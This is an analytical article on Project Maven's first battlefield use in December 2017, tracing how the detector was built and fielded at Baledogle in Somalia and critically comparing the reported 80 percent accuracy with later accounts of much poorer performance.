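# Project Maven's first use in the field: AI on military drone video, December 2017

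## Why the Pentagon wanted software to watch drone video, and how it was prepared in 2017

Project Maven is a United States Department of Defense programme that brings commercial artificial intelligence into military intelligence work. Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, launched it in April 2017 under the formal name Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team. About eight months later, in December 2017, the team delivered its first software to special operations units, whose analysts ran it on live drone video. The software used deep learning, the method behind modern image recognition, and this was the first time the department had tried commercial-standard deep learning in a combat theatre. Officials presented the deployment as a quick success. But according to accounts from 2020 and 2026 that draw on interviews with people involved, the software worked poorly and some of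 its first users switched it off.

### The video backlog

Full-motion video is the continuous footage that a camera on a drone or aircraft sends back. Maven was to start with small "tactical" drones, which serve a unit nearby. Gregory Allen (2017), in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, gave the example of the ScanEagle, a surveillance drone that can fly for many hours. Larger aircraft such as the MQ-1C Gray Eagle and the MQ-9 Reaper were to follow. Allen wrote that their pictures look more or less like Google Earth and that one drone produces many terabytes of data a day.

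Before soldiers can use drone video, analysts have to clean up the feed, interpret what it shows and pass their findings to the unit that needs them. The military calls this work processing, exploitation and dissemination, or PED. In 2017 analysts did nearly all of it by hand. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, the Air Force officer in charge of Maven, described the routine in Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017). Analysts worked in teams of three, typed what they saw into spreadsheets, and spent 80 percent of their time on "mundane, administrative tasks". About 60 percent of the video showed nothing of interest, because the aircraft was still on its way to or from the place it was sent to film. According to Allen, a team working around the clock could watch only a fraction of one drone's video, and nobody looked at most of the rest.

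The department was hiring analysts as fast as it could, but they still couldn't keep up with the video. Richard Shultz, a professor at Tufts University, and Gen. Richard Clarke, then the commander of US Special Operations Command, collected figures on the amount of footage in a 2020 essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. In 2011 American drones sent back more than 327,000 hours of footage, which would take 37 years to watch. One estimate for 2017 was roughly 700,000 hours, or 80 years, from US Central Command, which covers the Middle East. Because the first figure covers all American drones and the second only one command, they are a better guide to the scale of the problem than to its rate of growth.

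Special operations units felt the shortage most. The Obama administration kept regular ground forces out of the places where al-Qaeda's affiliates were growing and relied on small teams at remote bases, which needed drones to see what was around them. Most of the analysts worked in processing centres in the United States. When Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, visited Baghdad in 2016 and watched video from tactical drones, he asked who was doing the PED. Shultz and Clarke report that the answer was no one. Shanahan told C4ISRNET, a defence trade publication, that for the first time he could remember, the shortfall was more in PED than in aircraft.

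### From a working group to a programme

In October 2016 the office of the under secretary of defense for intelligence set up an Automation Working Group to look for a solution. Its members spent two months studying the options and visited leading AI companies, where engineers were already using computer vision (software that picks out objects in images) for self-driving cars. They concluded that the solution would have to come from Silicon Valley, not from the defence laboratories or the usual contractors. Their presentation opened with a slide of the AI billboards along Highway 101 south of San Francisco.

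Work liked the idea and asked to see it running. Jakub Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of a new history of Maven by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, that a member of the Pentagon staff then went to San Francisco and paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone videos. The model put a white dot on the screen each time one particular kind of object appeared. This showed that commercial methods could work on aerial images, though the model was still far from being able to handle many kinds of object on a live feed. Work was impressed and asked for a formal proposal, which the group had ready by mid-February 2017. He chose its title, *Modernizing PED for 21st Century Warfare: Go Big with Automation*.

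Work signed the founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), on 26 April 2017. The team's first task was to field technology to "augment or automate" PED for tactical drones and medium-altitude video, in support of the campaign against ISIS. The team was to organise the labelling of data, obtain algorithms, find the computing power, and fit the results into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. It reported directly to Work every month.

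The memo does not contain the year-end deadline that came to define the project. Kraus attributes the deadline to Work. Shanahan announced it in May, when he told Government Executive that he wanted to deliver something to the troops within the calendar year, "probably the most aggressive schedule" anyone would hear from the department. Maven had no budget at that point and needed Congress to approve a transfer of $70 million. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) dates the money to two months after the April launch. Descriptions of Maven as a six-month effort count from the arrival of that money in June.

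Shanahan was Maven's director because Work's memo assigned the job to the Pentagon post he held, director for defense intelligence (warfighter support). He also became the project's public face. Col. Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, was its chief and ran it day to day. The team started with six members, none of whom was an expert in AI or computer science.

### What the founders wanted from it

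Cukor set out the aims at a conference in July 2017, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. He hoped one analyst would eventually do twice as much work as before, "potentially three times as much". The software would look for 38 classes of object, chosen with the fight against ISIS in mind. He said AI would assist the human operator and would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

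After interviewing Cukor every week for a year, Manson concluded that he and his backers had always meant to go beyond surveillance. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an extract from the book, she writes that they wanted AI to help them find people and objects to strike "from the outset". She told The Wire China that for several years people did not use the word "targeting" even in internal discussions, but that some of the founders said they had always had it in mind.

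Shanahan was already linking the technology to targeting in 2017. This contemporary evidence is useful because people who recall their intentions nine years later, after Maven has become a targeting system, may read the outcome back into the beginning. In May he listed targeting among the future uses he saw for the technology. On 16 November, in an interview that the military journal Over the Horizon, OTH (2018), published the following spring, he said analysts now needed map coordinates for the objects on their screens, to allow for "targeting and other operational activities". Cukor's July statement is compatible with this if read narrowly, since he ruled out, for the time being, a machine that selects targets, but not one that helps people find them. Sources who spoke to the Center for Public Integrity made the same distinction, saying that the software tagged objects so that analysts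 could narrow their focus on potential targets, but did not choose the targets or order strikes.

This distinction affects how good the software had to be. According to Allen, outside experts had advised the department to start with a narrow, data-rich problem where lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would not do great harm. Counting cars for a spreadsheet fits that description, but pointing out a person whom somebody may then decide to strike does not.

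### How software finds objects in video

Maven's first software was an object detector, a program that takes an image, draws a box around each object of interest and gives it a class such as "person" or "vehicle". To build one, people first go through thousands of images, drawing the boxes by hand and naming what is inside. Engineers then run this labelled data through a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. For every image, the network produces its own boxes and classes, a formula measures how far these are from the human ones, and the training procedure shifts each number slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the output comes close to the labels. Finally, the engineers test the network on labelled images they kept out of the training, because a network can reproduce the examples it was trained on and still fail on new ones.

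The early Maven detectors processed each video frame separately. Manson told Justin Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that if the software found an object in one frame and missed it in the next, the box on the analyst's screen flickered on and off. Each box also has a confidence level, and engineers set the minimum level at which a box appears. A box marks only a position in the picture. Working out the map coordinates is a separate step, called georegistration, for which the team was using a system called Minotaur.

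The two standard measures of a detector, precision and recall, can move in opposite directions. Precision is the share of its detections that are right, and recall is the share of the objects present that it finds.

precision = correct detections ÷ all detections

recall = correct detections ÷ all objects present

Suppose 100 vehicles appear in a stretch of footage, and the detector draws 80 boxes, 60 of them around vehicles. Precision is 60 out of 80, or 75 percent, and recall is 60 out of 100, or 60 percent. If engineers lower the confidence threshold and the detector draws 150 boxes, 90 of them right, recall rises to 90 percent and precision drops to 60 percent. An analyst searching for one hidden man would probably accept more false detections in exchange for fewer misses, but an analyst who has to check every box might not. A single "accuracy" figure, such as officials gave in December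 2017, could refer to either precision or recall. Precision is also lower over empty country, where there are fewer vehicles to find but just as many rocks and bushes to mistake for them.

Manson told The Wire China that the team had no baseline for how well human analysts performed, so it was hard to say whether the algorithms did better or worse than people.

Domain shift is the loss of accuracy when a model is used on scenes unlike those it was trained on. Manson said that once Maven's algorithms had become good enough in desert conditions, the military later tried them in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different, and accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower. In Ukraine they failed to recognise objects in snow. Engineers can guard against this by collecting training images that cover the conditions in which the detector will be used. Allen listed the ones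 that mattered for drones: altitude, viewing angle, image resolution and how crowded the scene is. The choice of footage was therefore one of the most important decisions of 2017, and later accounts disagree about where the footage came from.

### Collecting and labelling the footage

The department owned years of drone video but could use little of it. Manson reports that the old footage was kept in cupboards and that the team could not get it to work with current systems, so the team had to persuade one group after another to let it collect new material, including video from helicopters. The existing video was held in separate, unconnected stores with different levels of secrecy.

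The team's data engineers bought hard drives of several terabytes each, mailed them to units in the field and asked the units to copy their richest footage onto them. The drives then went to Special Operations Command's headquarters in Tampa, Florida. There, Shultz and Clarke write, handlers moved the data to a repository, reviewers selected what was suitable, and handlers moved the selected data to another system for labelling, then copied the labelled data back onto drives for the laboratory that developed the algorithms. Fifty or more drives were in circulation at any time.

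Labelling went badly at first. The team tried volunteers from the armed services, but their work was inconsistent and not good enough, and some scrawled expletives on the images in frustration. The team then turned to a series of companies, "with varying degrees of success", in Manson's words. In July Cukor spoke of an arrangement with a large data-labelling company whose services would run on both unclassified and classified networks. By mid-November Shanahan had such a company under contract. Allen reported that by December people had individually labelled more than 150,000 images, and that the team hoped to reach a million by the end of January.

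A first training set of 150,000 images is a respectable size, but less than an hour and a half of continuous video at thirty frames a second contains that many frames. The team surely drew its images from much more footage than that, but how much is unknown, as is the share of labels that were wrong. Both affect a detector at least as much as the number of images does.

Training also required computers the Pentagon did not have. The Pentagon had spent billions of dollars moving to the cloud but had designed none of that infrastructure for AI, so the team built its own clusters of graphics processors, the chips that handle the arithmetic of neural networks.

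### The vendors

The algorithms came from industry. Shanahan told OTH that the team had four start-ups under contract at once, two from Silicon Valley and two of a similar kind. He called this "the Darwinism approach". Each start-up received the same data and produced a different algorithm. Some algorithms suited full-motion video better than others, and the team planned to keep the less suitable ones for other problems.

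Shanahan did not name any of them. One was very probably Clarifai, a New York image-recognition company whose founder, Matt Zeiler, confirmed in 2018 that it had worked on Maven. According to Bloomberg's *How One AI Startup Decided to Embrace Military Work, Despite Controversy*, the department hired Clarifai in summer 2017 and about ten people worked on the project. A former employee put the contract at $7 million for six months.

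Google, the company most people associate with Maven, worked on a later schedule. Cukor had badly wanted its help, and approached its DeepMind and Google Brain research groups without success before its cloud business took the job. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes a Google sales executive describing the terms in September 2017 as $15 million over 18 months, through a contractor called ECS Federal, which kept Google's name out of sight. A Google spokesperson later told Fortune (2018) that the military was using TensorFlow, the company's free machine-learning software, on unclassified data. In October 2017 Google sent wide-area motion imagery, which covers a whole district at once, to a labelling firm called CrowdFlower. The Intercept (2019) reported that the firm's online pieceworkers did not know the job was for Google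 or the military.

No public source names the company whose model was fielded first, but it was almost certainly not Google. An internal timeline obtained by The Intercept shows that Google sent staff to Beale Air Force Base in California on 27 October 2017 to meet the analysts who would be its "primary testers starting June 2018", half a year after the first deployment. Shanahan's interview also suggests it was not Google, because he said that an unnamed big internet company was working on the Reaper and wide-area imagery, while the first delivery was for tactical drones. The remaining candidates are the four start-ups, including Clarifai, but Bloomberg does not report that Clarifai's model went first, and the team may have fielded more than one model.

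Shanahan gave that interview three weeks before the algorithms were due to reach special operations units in Africa. The team had finished a round of testing and validation and was putting the algorithms on tactical drones. He said they were not perfect. The plan had three sprints, and the first would cover only a limited number of object classes and aircraft. Cukor chose to use AI on the battlefield before it was reliable because he believed that was the only way to improve it. By Manson's account, this was among his most controversial decisions. Shanahan expected a rough start, mostly because people would not yet see what the tools could do. He predicted that for the first couple of months analysts would keep staring at a screen where the software was already tracking and identifying objects "perfectly well".

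## What officials reported in December 2017

Government Executive published the fullest account of the deployment in December 2017, a report by its sister site Defense One that drew on an interview with Shanahan. Earlier that month, intelligence analysts of US Special Operations Command had used Maven's software on live video from a ScanEagle drone at "an undisclosed location in the Middle East". The team behind the software had doubled from six people to 12.

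The reported location didn't quite fit the rest of the account. The team had trained the algorithms on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East, and Shanahan said the site looked different, with more scrub brush, fewer buildings and animals that had not appeared in certain videos. Another part of the Middle East could fit that description, but in OTH's *Interview with Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan* (2018) he had already placed the first units in Africa, and Manson has since put the site in Somalia.

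### From the video feed to the map

The software ran on the ground computers that received the drone's video, so the team did not have to modify the aircraft. Shanahan wanted to put it on the drones later as well. A unit could then keep using it after losing contact with the large processing centres in the United States.

The detector drew a box around each object it recognised in the video, labelled the object's class and showed a confidence level. According to Shanahan, it then tracked the object, which means keeping the same box on it as the object and the camera move. The tracking was probably weak, given the flickering boxes that Manson described to Hendrix.

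The team connected the detector to Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps program for "correlation and georegistration". Correlation means matching reports about the same object. For georegistration, a program generally uses the aircraft's position and height and the camera's direction to calculate where the line of sight through a point in the picture meets the ground. When the camera looks out at a shallow angle, small errors in these measurements can cause large errors in the calculated position. If a drone flying at 1,000 metres films a car 3 kilometres away and the recorded camera angle is wrong by half a degree, the car's position on the map is off by nearly 90 metres, a serious error for anyone planning a strike.

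Minotaur put the detected objects on a map. Analysts had previously done all of this by hand, and Shanahan called the new link "much needed". He did not give a figure for the accuracy of the coordinates. *Big Data at War*, by Shultz and Clarke for the Modern War Institute, describes a more limited tool that could show objects on a map but did not yet let analysts add location data to the video to watch and track what was in it.

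The software sometimes mistook one kind of object for another, and the analyst corrected it. Government Executive described this as helping the machine to learn. But the numbers inside this kind of detector normally stay fixed until engineers retrain it, so a correction helps only after someone has added it to the labelled data and trained a new version.

The team refined the algorithm six times in about eight days, which Shanahan called "maybe one of our most impressive achievements". That was fast for a department used to acquisition programmes that last years. The team seems to have been able to sustain this pace, because Graham Gilmer of the consulting firm Booz Allen told GCN (2018), a magazine on government technology, the following spring that it could update the algorithms almost daily. Neither Shanahan nor Gilmer explained what an update changed. It could have been anything from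 a full retraining on new footage to a different confidence threshold.

### The 60 and 80 percent figures

Government Executive reported that a few days into the trials, the computer correctly identified people, cars and types of building "about 60 percent of the time". After just over a week and a handful of updates, accuracy had risen to around 80 percent. The team expected to do better in January, when it would send the technology "back to war" with new software and hardware. That wording suggests that the December deployment was a short trial and that continuous use had not yet begun.

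The reporter gave both figures without naming a source. They probably came from Shanahan, the only person in the article who speaks for the project, but none of his quoted remarks contains a percentage. Cukor is not known to have given an accuracy figure for the deployment, and the productivity figure that the Department of Defense reported in July was a target, not a result. He remained guarded in his later interviews with Manson, who told The Wire China that he "never shared operational details" with her.

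Other outlets soon repeated the higher figure. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gave an "accuracy rate of about 80 percent" and credited Defense One. International Business Times UK's *What is Project Maven* reported 80 percent accuracy "in identifying targets", although the original sentence covered people, cars and buildings without calling any of them targets. These articles add no evidence, so the only public evidence for the 80 percent figure is one unattributed sentence.

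That sentence is also hard to interpret. Suppose 100 objects are in view and the software draws 90 boxes. Sixty boxes are around real objects and have the right class. Ten are around real objects but have the wrong class, such as a car marked as a building. Twenty are around rocks, bushes and shadows. Someone could describe this performance with any of three percentages.

| What "correct" might mean | Calculation | Result |
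|---|---|---|
| Share of the objects present that the software found and classed correctly (recall) | 60 ÷ 100 | 60% |
| Share of the boxes that were right (precision) | 60 ÷ 90 | 67% |
| Share of the objects it found that it also classed correctly | 60 ÷ 70 | 86% |

The figures seem most likely to be precision, because it is the easiest to measure at a forward base. An analyst only has to look at the boxes the software drew and count the correct ones. To measure recall, someone must first mark every object in the footage, including those the software missed. If the figures were precision, two in five boxes were wrong at first and one in five were wrong after the updates.

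Engineers can also raise precision without improving the detector, by setting a stricter confidence threshold. If a stricter threshold makes the software in the example above draw only 50 boxes, 40 of them right, precision rises from 67 to 80 percent while recall drops from 60 to 40 percent. The team may well have made real progress in those eight days, but a rise to 80 percent doesn't prove it unless the other measure held steady.

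Depending on the mix of objects, the average could also hide poor results on people, who matter most to special operations analysts. Buildings are large and don't move, while a person seen from a drone may be a few pixels across. If 60 of the 100 objects are buildings and the software gets 57 of them right, it can miss or misname 17 of the 40 people and cars and still score 80 percent overall.

The score also depends on whether the team counted frames or objects. A car that stays in view for ten seconds appears in 300 frames of video at the usual thirty frames a second. If the software finds it in 180 of them, the score is 60 percent by frames and 100 percent by cars. Counting frames also makes a test look bigger than it is, since thousands of frames may show only a few dozen different objects. An improvement from 60 to 80 percent could easily be luck if each test had 20 objects, with 12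 right the first time and 16 the second, but it almost certainly would not be if each had 500 different objects.

Shanahan said that a new location always differs from the training footage, and that this is why refining the algorithm in the first five days is so important. A unit receiving the software somewhere new should therefore have expected a figure nearer 60 percent than 80. It might have been lower still at first, because the team took its first measurement only after a few days, when it may already have refined the algorithm once or twice. Nobody published a figure for the first day. It is unclear whether the team measured the 80 percent on fresh video or on footage it had already used for the refinements, which would have inflated the result.

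Officials did not publish the metric, the sample size, the results for each class or the number of false alarms per hour. The last of these may have mattered most to the people watching the screen. Analysts spent much of their time on video with nothing of interest in it, where every box the software drew was a false alarm. A test on selected clips full of cars and houses would include few of these false alarms.

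Shanahan told OTH that the first of the three planned sprints would involve a limited number of "threshold and objective requirements", the Pentagon's terms for the minimum acceptable performance and the performance it hopes for. He did not give the values, so outsiders cannot tell whether 80 percent met the minimum.

### Compared with what?

Even if the 80 percent figure had been well defined, the team had no human baseline to compare it with. Manson told The Wire China that members of the team also argued that the comparison was unfair to the software, because an algorithm could search far more territory than a person could and pass what it found to a human for checking. That argument is reasonable for a detector that covers video nobody would otherwise watch, but it applies less well to the December trial, in which the software processed the same feed from one small drone that the analysts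 were watching.

In a later comparison, human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. By Kraus's account, the corps began testing Maven's later software platform only in 2020, so the result is weak evidence about the algorithms of 2017. Still, trained analysts also got a fair number of objects wrong. The 80 percent reported in December would be close to human performance if it came from a similar test, but there is no sign that it did.

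Outsiders are unlikely to settle these questions through official records. In December 2018 Lisa Hershman, the department's acting chief management officer, exempted information about Maven from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government documents. The statement attached to the *Determination of the Chief Management Officer* (2018) covers training data, testing, performance metrics and the locations where the military used the software. Hershman acknowledged that releasing the information had some public value but decided that it would show adversaries the technology's weaknesses. That concern is plausible for a system in use, but the exemption also means that the department has never had to back up the 2017 figures.

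### A prototype with large plans

Shanahan was fairly careful in his claims. He called the deployment "prototype warfare", which he had explained to OTH in November as delivering software quickly, knowing that it was imperfect, and improving it in use. He thought an algorithm would probably be obsolete, or at least less useful, after about six months. He also avoided promising that Maven would save on staff. He said the last thing the department needed was for decision-makers to start "pulling people away before we are ready", and he did not believe anyone had ever shown a saving in people. He wanted to give analysts time to think. In December he claimed only a first step towards that, "a little bit of time back", and did not say how much.

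Shanahan planned for the team to give the algorithms to more units with small tactical drones in the coming months. The larger Predator and Reaper drones were to follow by the next summer, slightly later than the spring date he had given in November. The team would then move on to Gorgon Stare, a set of cameras on a Reaper that can film a whole town at once. Shanahan called it the "PhD-level problem" because of the labelling and training it would require. At a conference held by the chipmaker Nvidia, he also spoke of adapting the technology to spy satellites, radar and other regions. He told Government Executive that he could think of no part of the department that was not ripe for AI.

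The expansion went ahead without proof that the first version worked well. This fit the prototype approach, since the team expected to learn from each deployment. It also meant that no result from the December trial would have stopped the next step.

### Allen's verdict

The strongest praise came from Allen, who was outside the department and had written a study of AI and national security for an intelligence research agency. In his *Bulletin* article of 21 December, he called Maven a "frankly incredible success" and wrote that its technologies were "getting strong praise from their military intelligence users" and that the project had more than justified its price of about $70 million. He repeated this praise on 30 December in a CNN commentary, which Fox 13 also ran as *The Pentagon is using AI to fight ISIS* (2017). In it, he compared the military's adoption of commercial machine learning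 to the first use of heat-seeking missiles, and wrote that 99 percent of drone video was never analysed.

Much of this praise is for the speed of the work. Allen was right that six months from funding to fielding was unusual for the Pentagon, but that speed is not evidence that the detector worked well.

His claims about the software itself have much less support. He gave no accuracy figure in either piece, and he neither named nor quoted a user. The analysts whose feedback he described in any detail had tried the alpha and beta versions during development, so some of the praise may have come from them rather than the unit in the field. No one could have used the fielded version for more than three weeks. Allen nevertheless called the software a "high-quality, field-ready capability", while Shanahan was still calling it a prototype.

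## What later accounts say happened

The public learned little more about the December deployment until 2020, when Shultz and Clarke described it in their Modern War Institute essay. Clarke then headed Special Operations Command, whose units had been Maven's first users. The essay mostly promotes the partnership, so its criticisms of the first software are worth taking seriously.

Teams from a naval special warfare group, part of the branch that includes the Navy SEALs, received the software first. They were not immediately impressed, though they said they could see its potential. The command's counterterrorism teams got it later, in other places, and reacted similarly. The detector could put boxes around vehicles, buildings and people, but only about 50 percent of its detections were accurate. It was also poor at telling men, women and children apart, a serious weakness for a unit that has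 to decide whether the people in a house are fighters.

Gen. Tony Thomas, Clarke's predecessor, had told his deployed units to experiment relentlessly with the new tools, and they were willing testers. Maven sent software engineers to work beside them, an approach the team called "field to learn". The engineers had assumed that they only needed to find the best algorithms, but much of the technical trouble came from fitting these into the units' older systems, and they eventually needed a new interface from a commercial vendor. Their early attempts to retrain the algorithms at remote bases, using operators' comments, also went badly. That is hard to reconcile with the six refinements in about eight days that Shanahan was proud of, unless most of those were small adjustments.

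The operators' requests suggest some of what the first version could not do. According to Shultz and Clarke, they wanted to click on a detected object to create a target record, get alerts about activity just outside the area an analyst was watching, and track an object once the software had found it. Shanahan had said in December that the software was already tracking objects, so either the tracking was too poor to be useful or some units did not have it.

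### Baledogle

Manson is the source for the name of the first site and most of the detail about what happened there. She told Hendrix that the team took its first algorithms to Baledogle in Somalia, which Somaliland Current describes as a US drone and training outpost about 60 miles from the capital. The armed services were resisting Maven, so the team relied on people it already knew, and one member knew a commander in Somalia. A failure there would also upset fewer people. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, quotes Colin Carroll, Maven's integration lead, telling Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan. These are understandable reasons for picking a test site, but none concerns whether the software suited the place.

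Getting the software onto the base's computers was difficult. The team had no cloud service to deliver it through, and anything it installed on a military system had to satisfy a long list of cybersecurity requirements and internal checks. Manson said the team cut corners wherever it could. Cukor told people not to break the law, but he was less concerned about breaking policy.

The early models came from commercial work. Manson told the American public broadcaster NPR, in an interview that Texas Public Radio published as *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), that they could at first recognise the tiers of a wedding cake, bridal veils and a groom's suit. Engineers often retrain an existing network because it has already learned to pick out edges and textures and so needs fewer new examples. But drone video is shot from above and from much farther away than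 wedding photographs. The retrained models mistook trees for people, rocks for buildings and, in one case, a cloud for a school bus.

*Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, places only the school buses in Somalia in 2017 and the trees and rocks in Afghanistan a year later. The school bus is a strange mistake for a detector whose 38 classes Cukor's team had chosen for the fight against ISIS. If school buses were not among those classes, the label may have been left over from the commercial training, though that is a guess.

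The frame-by-frame detection also made the boxes flicker. Suppose the video runs at 30 frames a second and the detector finds a truck in 80 percent of the frames. If the misses fall at random, the box vanishes about five times a second (30 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 4.8), and only about one second in 800 passes without a gap. A detector that found the truck in 95 percent of the frames would still lose it more than once a second. Real misses tend to come in runs, since neighbouring frames look alike, so the boxes probably vanished less often and stayed missing for longer. Even so, the flicker on a street with ten vehicles would have been very unpleasant to watch.

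Engineers can reduce flicker by combining frames. For instance, the program might show a box only if the detector has found the object in at least three of the last five frames, a kind of rule radar engineers had used for decades. With the same 80 percent detector and random misses, the truck has a box about 94 percent of the time. The rule also removes many false detections, so a rock that the detector mistakes for a car in 20 percent of frames would have a box only about 6 percent of the time. However, the box appears about a tenth of a second late, and the program has to match detections from one frame to the next, which is hard when the camera swings around or vehicles pass close together. Judging from Manson's description, the first version either had no such step or had one that did not work well.

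She told Hendrix that the software was also "picking up everything". Even correct boxes around parked cars are a nuisance to an analyst who is following one man and already knows the cars are there. The analysts very quickly stopped using it. Kraus writes that the operators found the software useless and disconnected it, and quotes Manson's remark that it "may as well have been in a closet". Shanahan had expected people to be slow to see its potential, but the operators at Baledogle seem to have rejected it because of what it showed on their screens.

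The mistakes had limited consequences because the team was not yet feeding the software's output into operations. Manson told NPR that the team ran the algorithms "over" operations at forward centres, so the software processed the video while analysts still relied on their own viewing. She said the errors led to "fury and a lack of take up".

She did not say in these interviews whether the operators gave up during the eight days of refinements or afterward. Engineers could have kept testing the detector either way, so the team may have reached its 80 percent on a system that no analyst was using.

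### The person in the bushes

To win the operators back, Maven sent someone who understood drone-video analysis. Kraus describes this person as a contractor. Manson told Hendrix that the newcomer in effect became free labour for the analysts, working among them and encouraging them to switch the algorithms back on and adjust how they used them. One question was whether to mark a person with a box or a blob. A blob may be easier to see on a crowded screen, but unlike a box, it can hide what the person has on their shoulder, which an analyst needs to see in case it is a weapon.

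During a live American raid, an algorithm marked a person hiding in the bushes whom nobody watching the video had seen. The hidden person could have killed some of the troops. By then even the specialist sent to promote Maven thought it would never work, but the detection began to change the minds of the project's more sceptical supporters.

That one success mattered more to the people on the raid than it does as evidence of how good the detector was. Software that puts boxes on a great many bushes will sometimes put one on a bush with a person in it. Judging the detector would require knowing how many empty bushes it marked and how many hidden people it missed on other days. But a detector can be wrong most of the time and still be useful for this job. If it marks 20 bushes and one of them hides a gunman, 95 percent of its detections are false, but the troops would still want to know, as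 long as somebody has time to check all 20. This may be why some users came to like the software even though, as Kraus reports, its detections were still incorrect more than half the time. Manson told Hendrix that it remained "extremely shonky for years after that".

### The place and the enemy

Government Executive put the December trial in the Middle East, but Shanahan had told OTH a few weeks earlier, in an interview not yet published, that the first units were in Africa. Manson's reporting agrees with Shanahan's November account, as does the scrubby landscape Shanahan described in December. The involvement of naval special warfare teams also fits Somalia. The World (2017), a public radio programme, reported in May that a Navy SEAL had just died in combat there. That report shows only that SEALs were in the country, and the teams that tested Maven may have been different ones. Taken together,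 the evidence that Somalia was the first site is strong.

The department may have wanted to keep the country secret, or somebody may have used "Middle East" loosely. Manson used the term loosely in her interview with The Wire China. When asked about Maven's first field tests in the Middle East, she explained why the team had focused on that region and gave "places like Somalia, Iraq and Afghanistan" as examples.

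A third possibility is that the article treated two deployments as one. Shabibi, citing Manson's book, writes that the US military introduced Maven in Iraq and Syria in December 2017 as well as at Baledogle. Both could have happened, because Shultz and Clarke describe a later delivery to counterterrorism teams in other parts of the war zone, though they give no date or country. But if the team had trained the software on Middle Eastern video, footage from Iraq or Syria should have been fairly similar to the training video, so the trial that Shanahan described in December was probably the Somali one.

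The enemy at Baledogle was mainly al-Shabaab, a group allied with al-Qaeda. Shabibi writes that the United States had by then conducted raids and drone strikes in Somalia for more than a decade, most prominently against al-Shabaab. ISIS also had a small branch in the country, but its fighters were in the mountains of the far north-east, roughly a thousand kilometres from Baledogle, and a ScanEagle normally stays within about a hundred kilometres of its ground station. If the drone flew from Baledogle or nearby, its video almost certainly showed al-Shabaab's part of the country. Work's memo had set up Maven to support the campaign against ISIS, and special operations units were fighting both ISIS and al-Qaeda, so the official description was fair for the programme as a whole but misleading about the first site.

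### The training footage

Accounts also conflict over where the training video came from. According to Government Executive's article, it was archived drone video from the Middle East, but Shabibi writes that the team first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia.

Two other statements by Manson do not settle the matter. She told Fresh Air (2026), a public radio interview programme, that the computer vision "had been trained on the Middle East", but she was explaining why it failed in the Ukrainian snow in 2022, after engineers had spent years retraining the models. In the extract from her book, she mentions drone footage "taken across Asia and the Middle East", meaning the video that Maven was supposed to sort through.

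Shanahan's remark about the unfamiliar scrub and animals is the best available evidence of where the training footage came from, and it suggests the Middle East. Thousands of hours of Somali video should have included similar scenery. Some doubt remains, because an article that placed a Somali trial in the Middle East could have used the term just as loosely for the footage, and video of Somali towns might look quite different from video of the bush. The description of the footage as "archived" is also slightly doubtful, since Manson told The Wire China that the team's several years of old footage were unusable.

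Both accounts could be partly right. The engineers may have trained the first detector on Middle Eastern video, then added Somali video once they had a unit there to record it. They were already collecting footage by mailing hard drives to units in the field. Shabibi's account would then fit the versions of the detector that came after the deployment, but not the first one.

How harshly to judge the software depends on where its training video came from. Somalia would be a hard test for a detector trained on video from Iraq, so poor results there would be unsurprising. The same results would be much more concerning if the team had trained it on video from Somalia.

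### 80 percent or 50 percent

The December figure of about 80 percent and the later figures of 50 percent or less may measure different things, since nobody has published a definition for any of them. Shultz and Clarke refer to the "accuracy of detections", and Kraus refers to incorrect detections. Both seem to describe precision, the share of detections that were correct. The December figure might cover only how often the software correctly classified real objects it had found.

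In a hypothetical set of 100 boxes drawn by the software, 60 are around real objects and 40 are around rocks, bushes and shadows. If the software gives the right class to 48 of the 60 real objects, a tester who leaves out the other 40 boxes reports an accuracy of 80 percent (48 ÷ 60), while an analyst who has to look at every box finds that 48 percent are right.

If the 80 percent was precision too, the choice of video could explain the gap. A detector that draws one false box a minute, regardless of the scene, would draw 25 in 25 minutes of video of a busy road. If it also correctly boxed 100 vehicles in that time, 80 percent of its boxes would be right. If the next 100 vehicles took 100 minutes to appear, the same detector would draw 100 false boxes, and its precision would fall to 50 percent. Precision would therefore be higher in a test on busy clips than over hours of video of thinly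 settled country.

Time and place probably mattered as well. The 80 percent figure came after more than a week of adjustments at one site, while the 50 percent figure may cover several units, each starting with software not yet adjusted to its surroundings. But a bad first few days cannot fully explain the difference, because Kraus places the high error rate after the specialist's work and the raid. Either the December improvement was short-lived, or the 80 percent figure never described ordinary use.

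The people who supplied the numbers also had an interest in how they looked. In December 2017 the project had just met a very tight deadline and its leaders wanted to expand it, so anyone giving a reporter a single figure would have been tempted to pick the latest and highest. The people looking back in 2020 and 2026 knew that Maven had survived and grown, and a poor start makes the later progress more impressive. Shultz and Clarke may also have spoken to some of the same people as Manson, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate measurements would be.

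Most likely, the 80 percent was a real result from a favourable test, and the lower figures are closer to what the analysts saw. The analysts' decision to disconnect the software is weaker evidence for this than it first appears, because boxes that vanish several times a second would make people stop using even an accurate detector.

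## What the team learned, and what later use and civilian-harm data show

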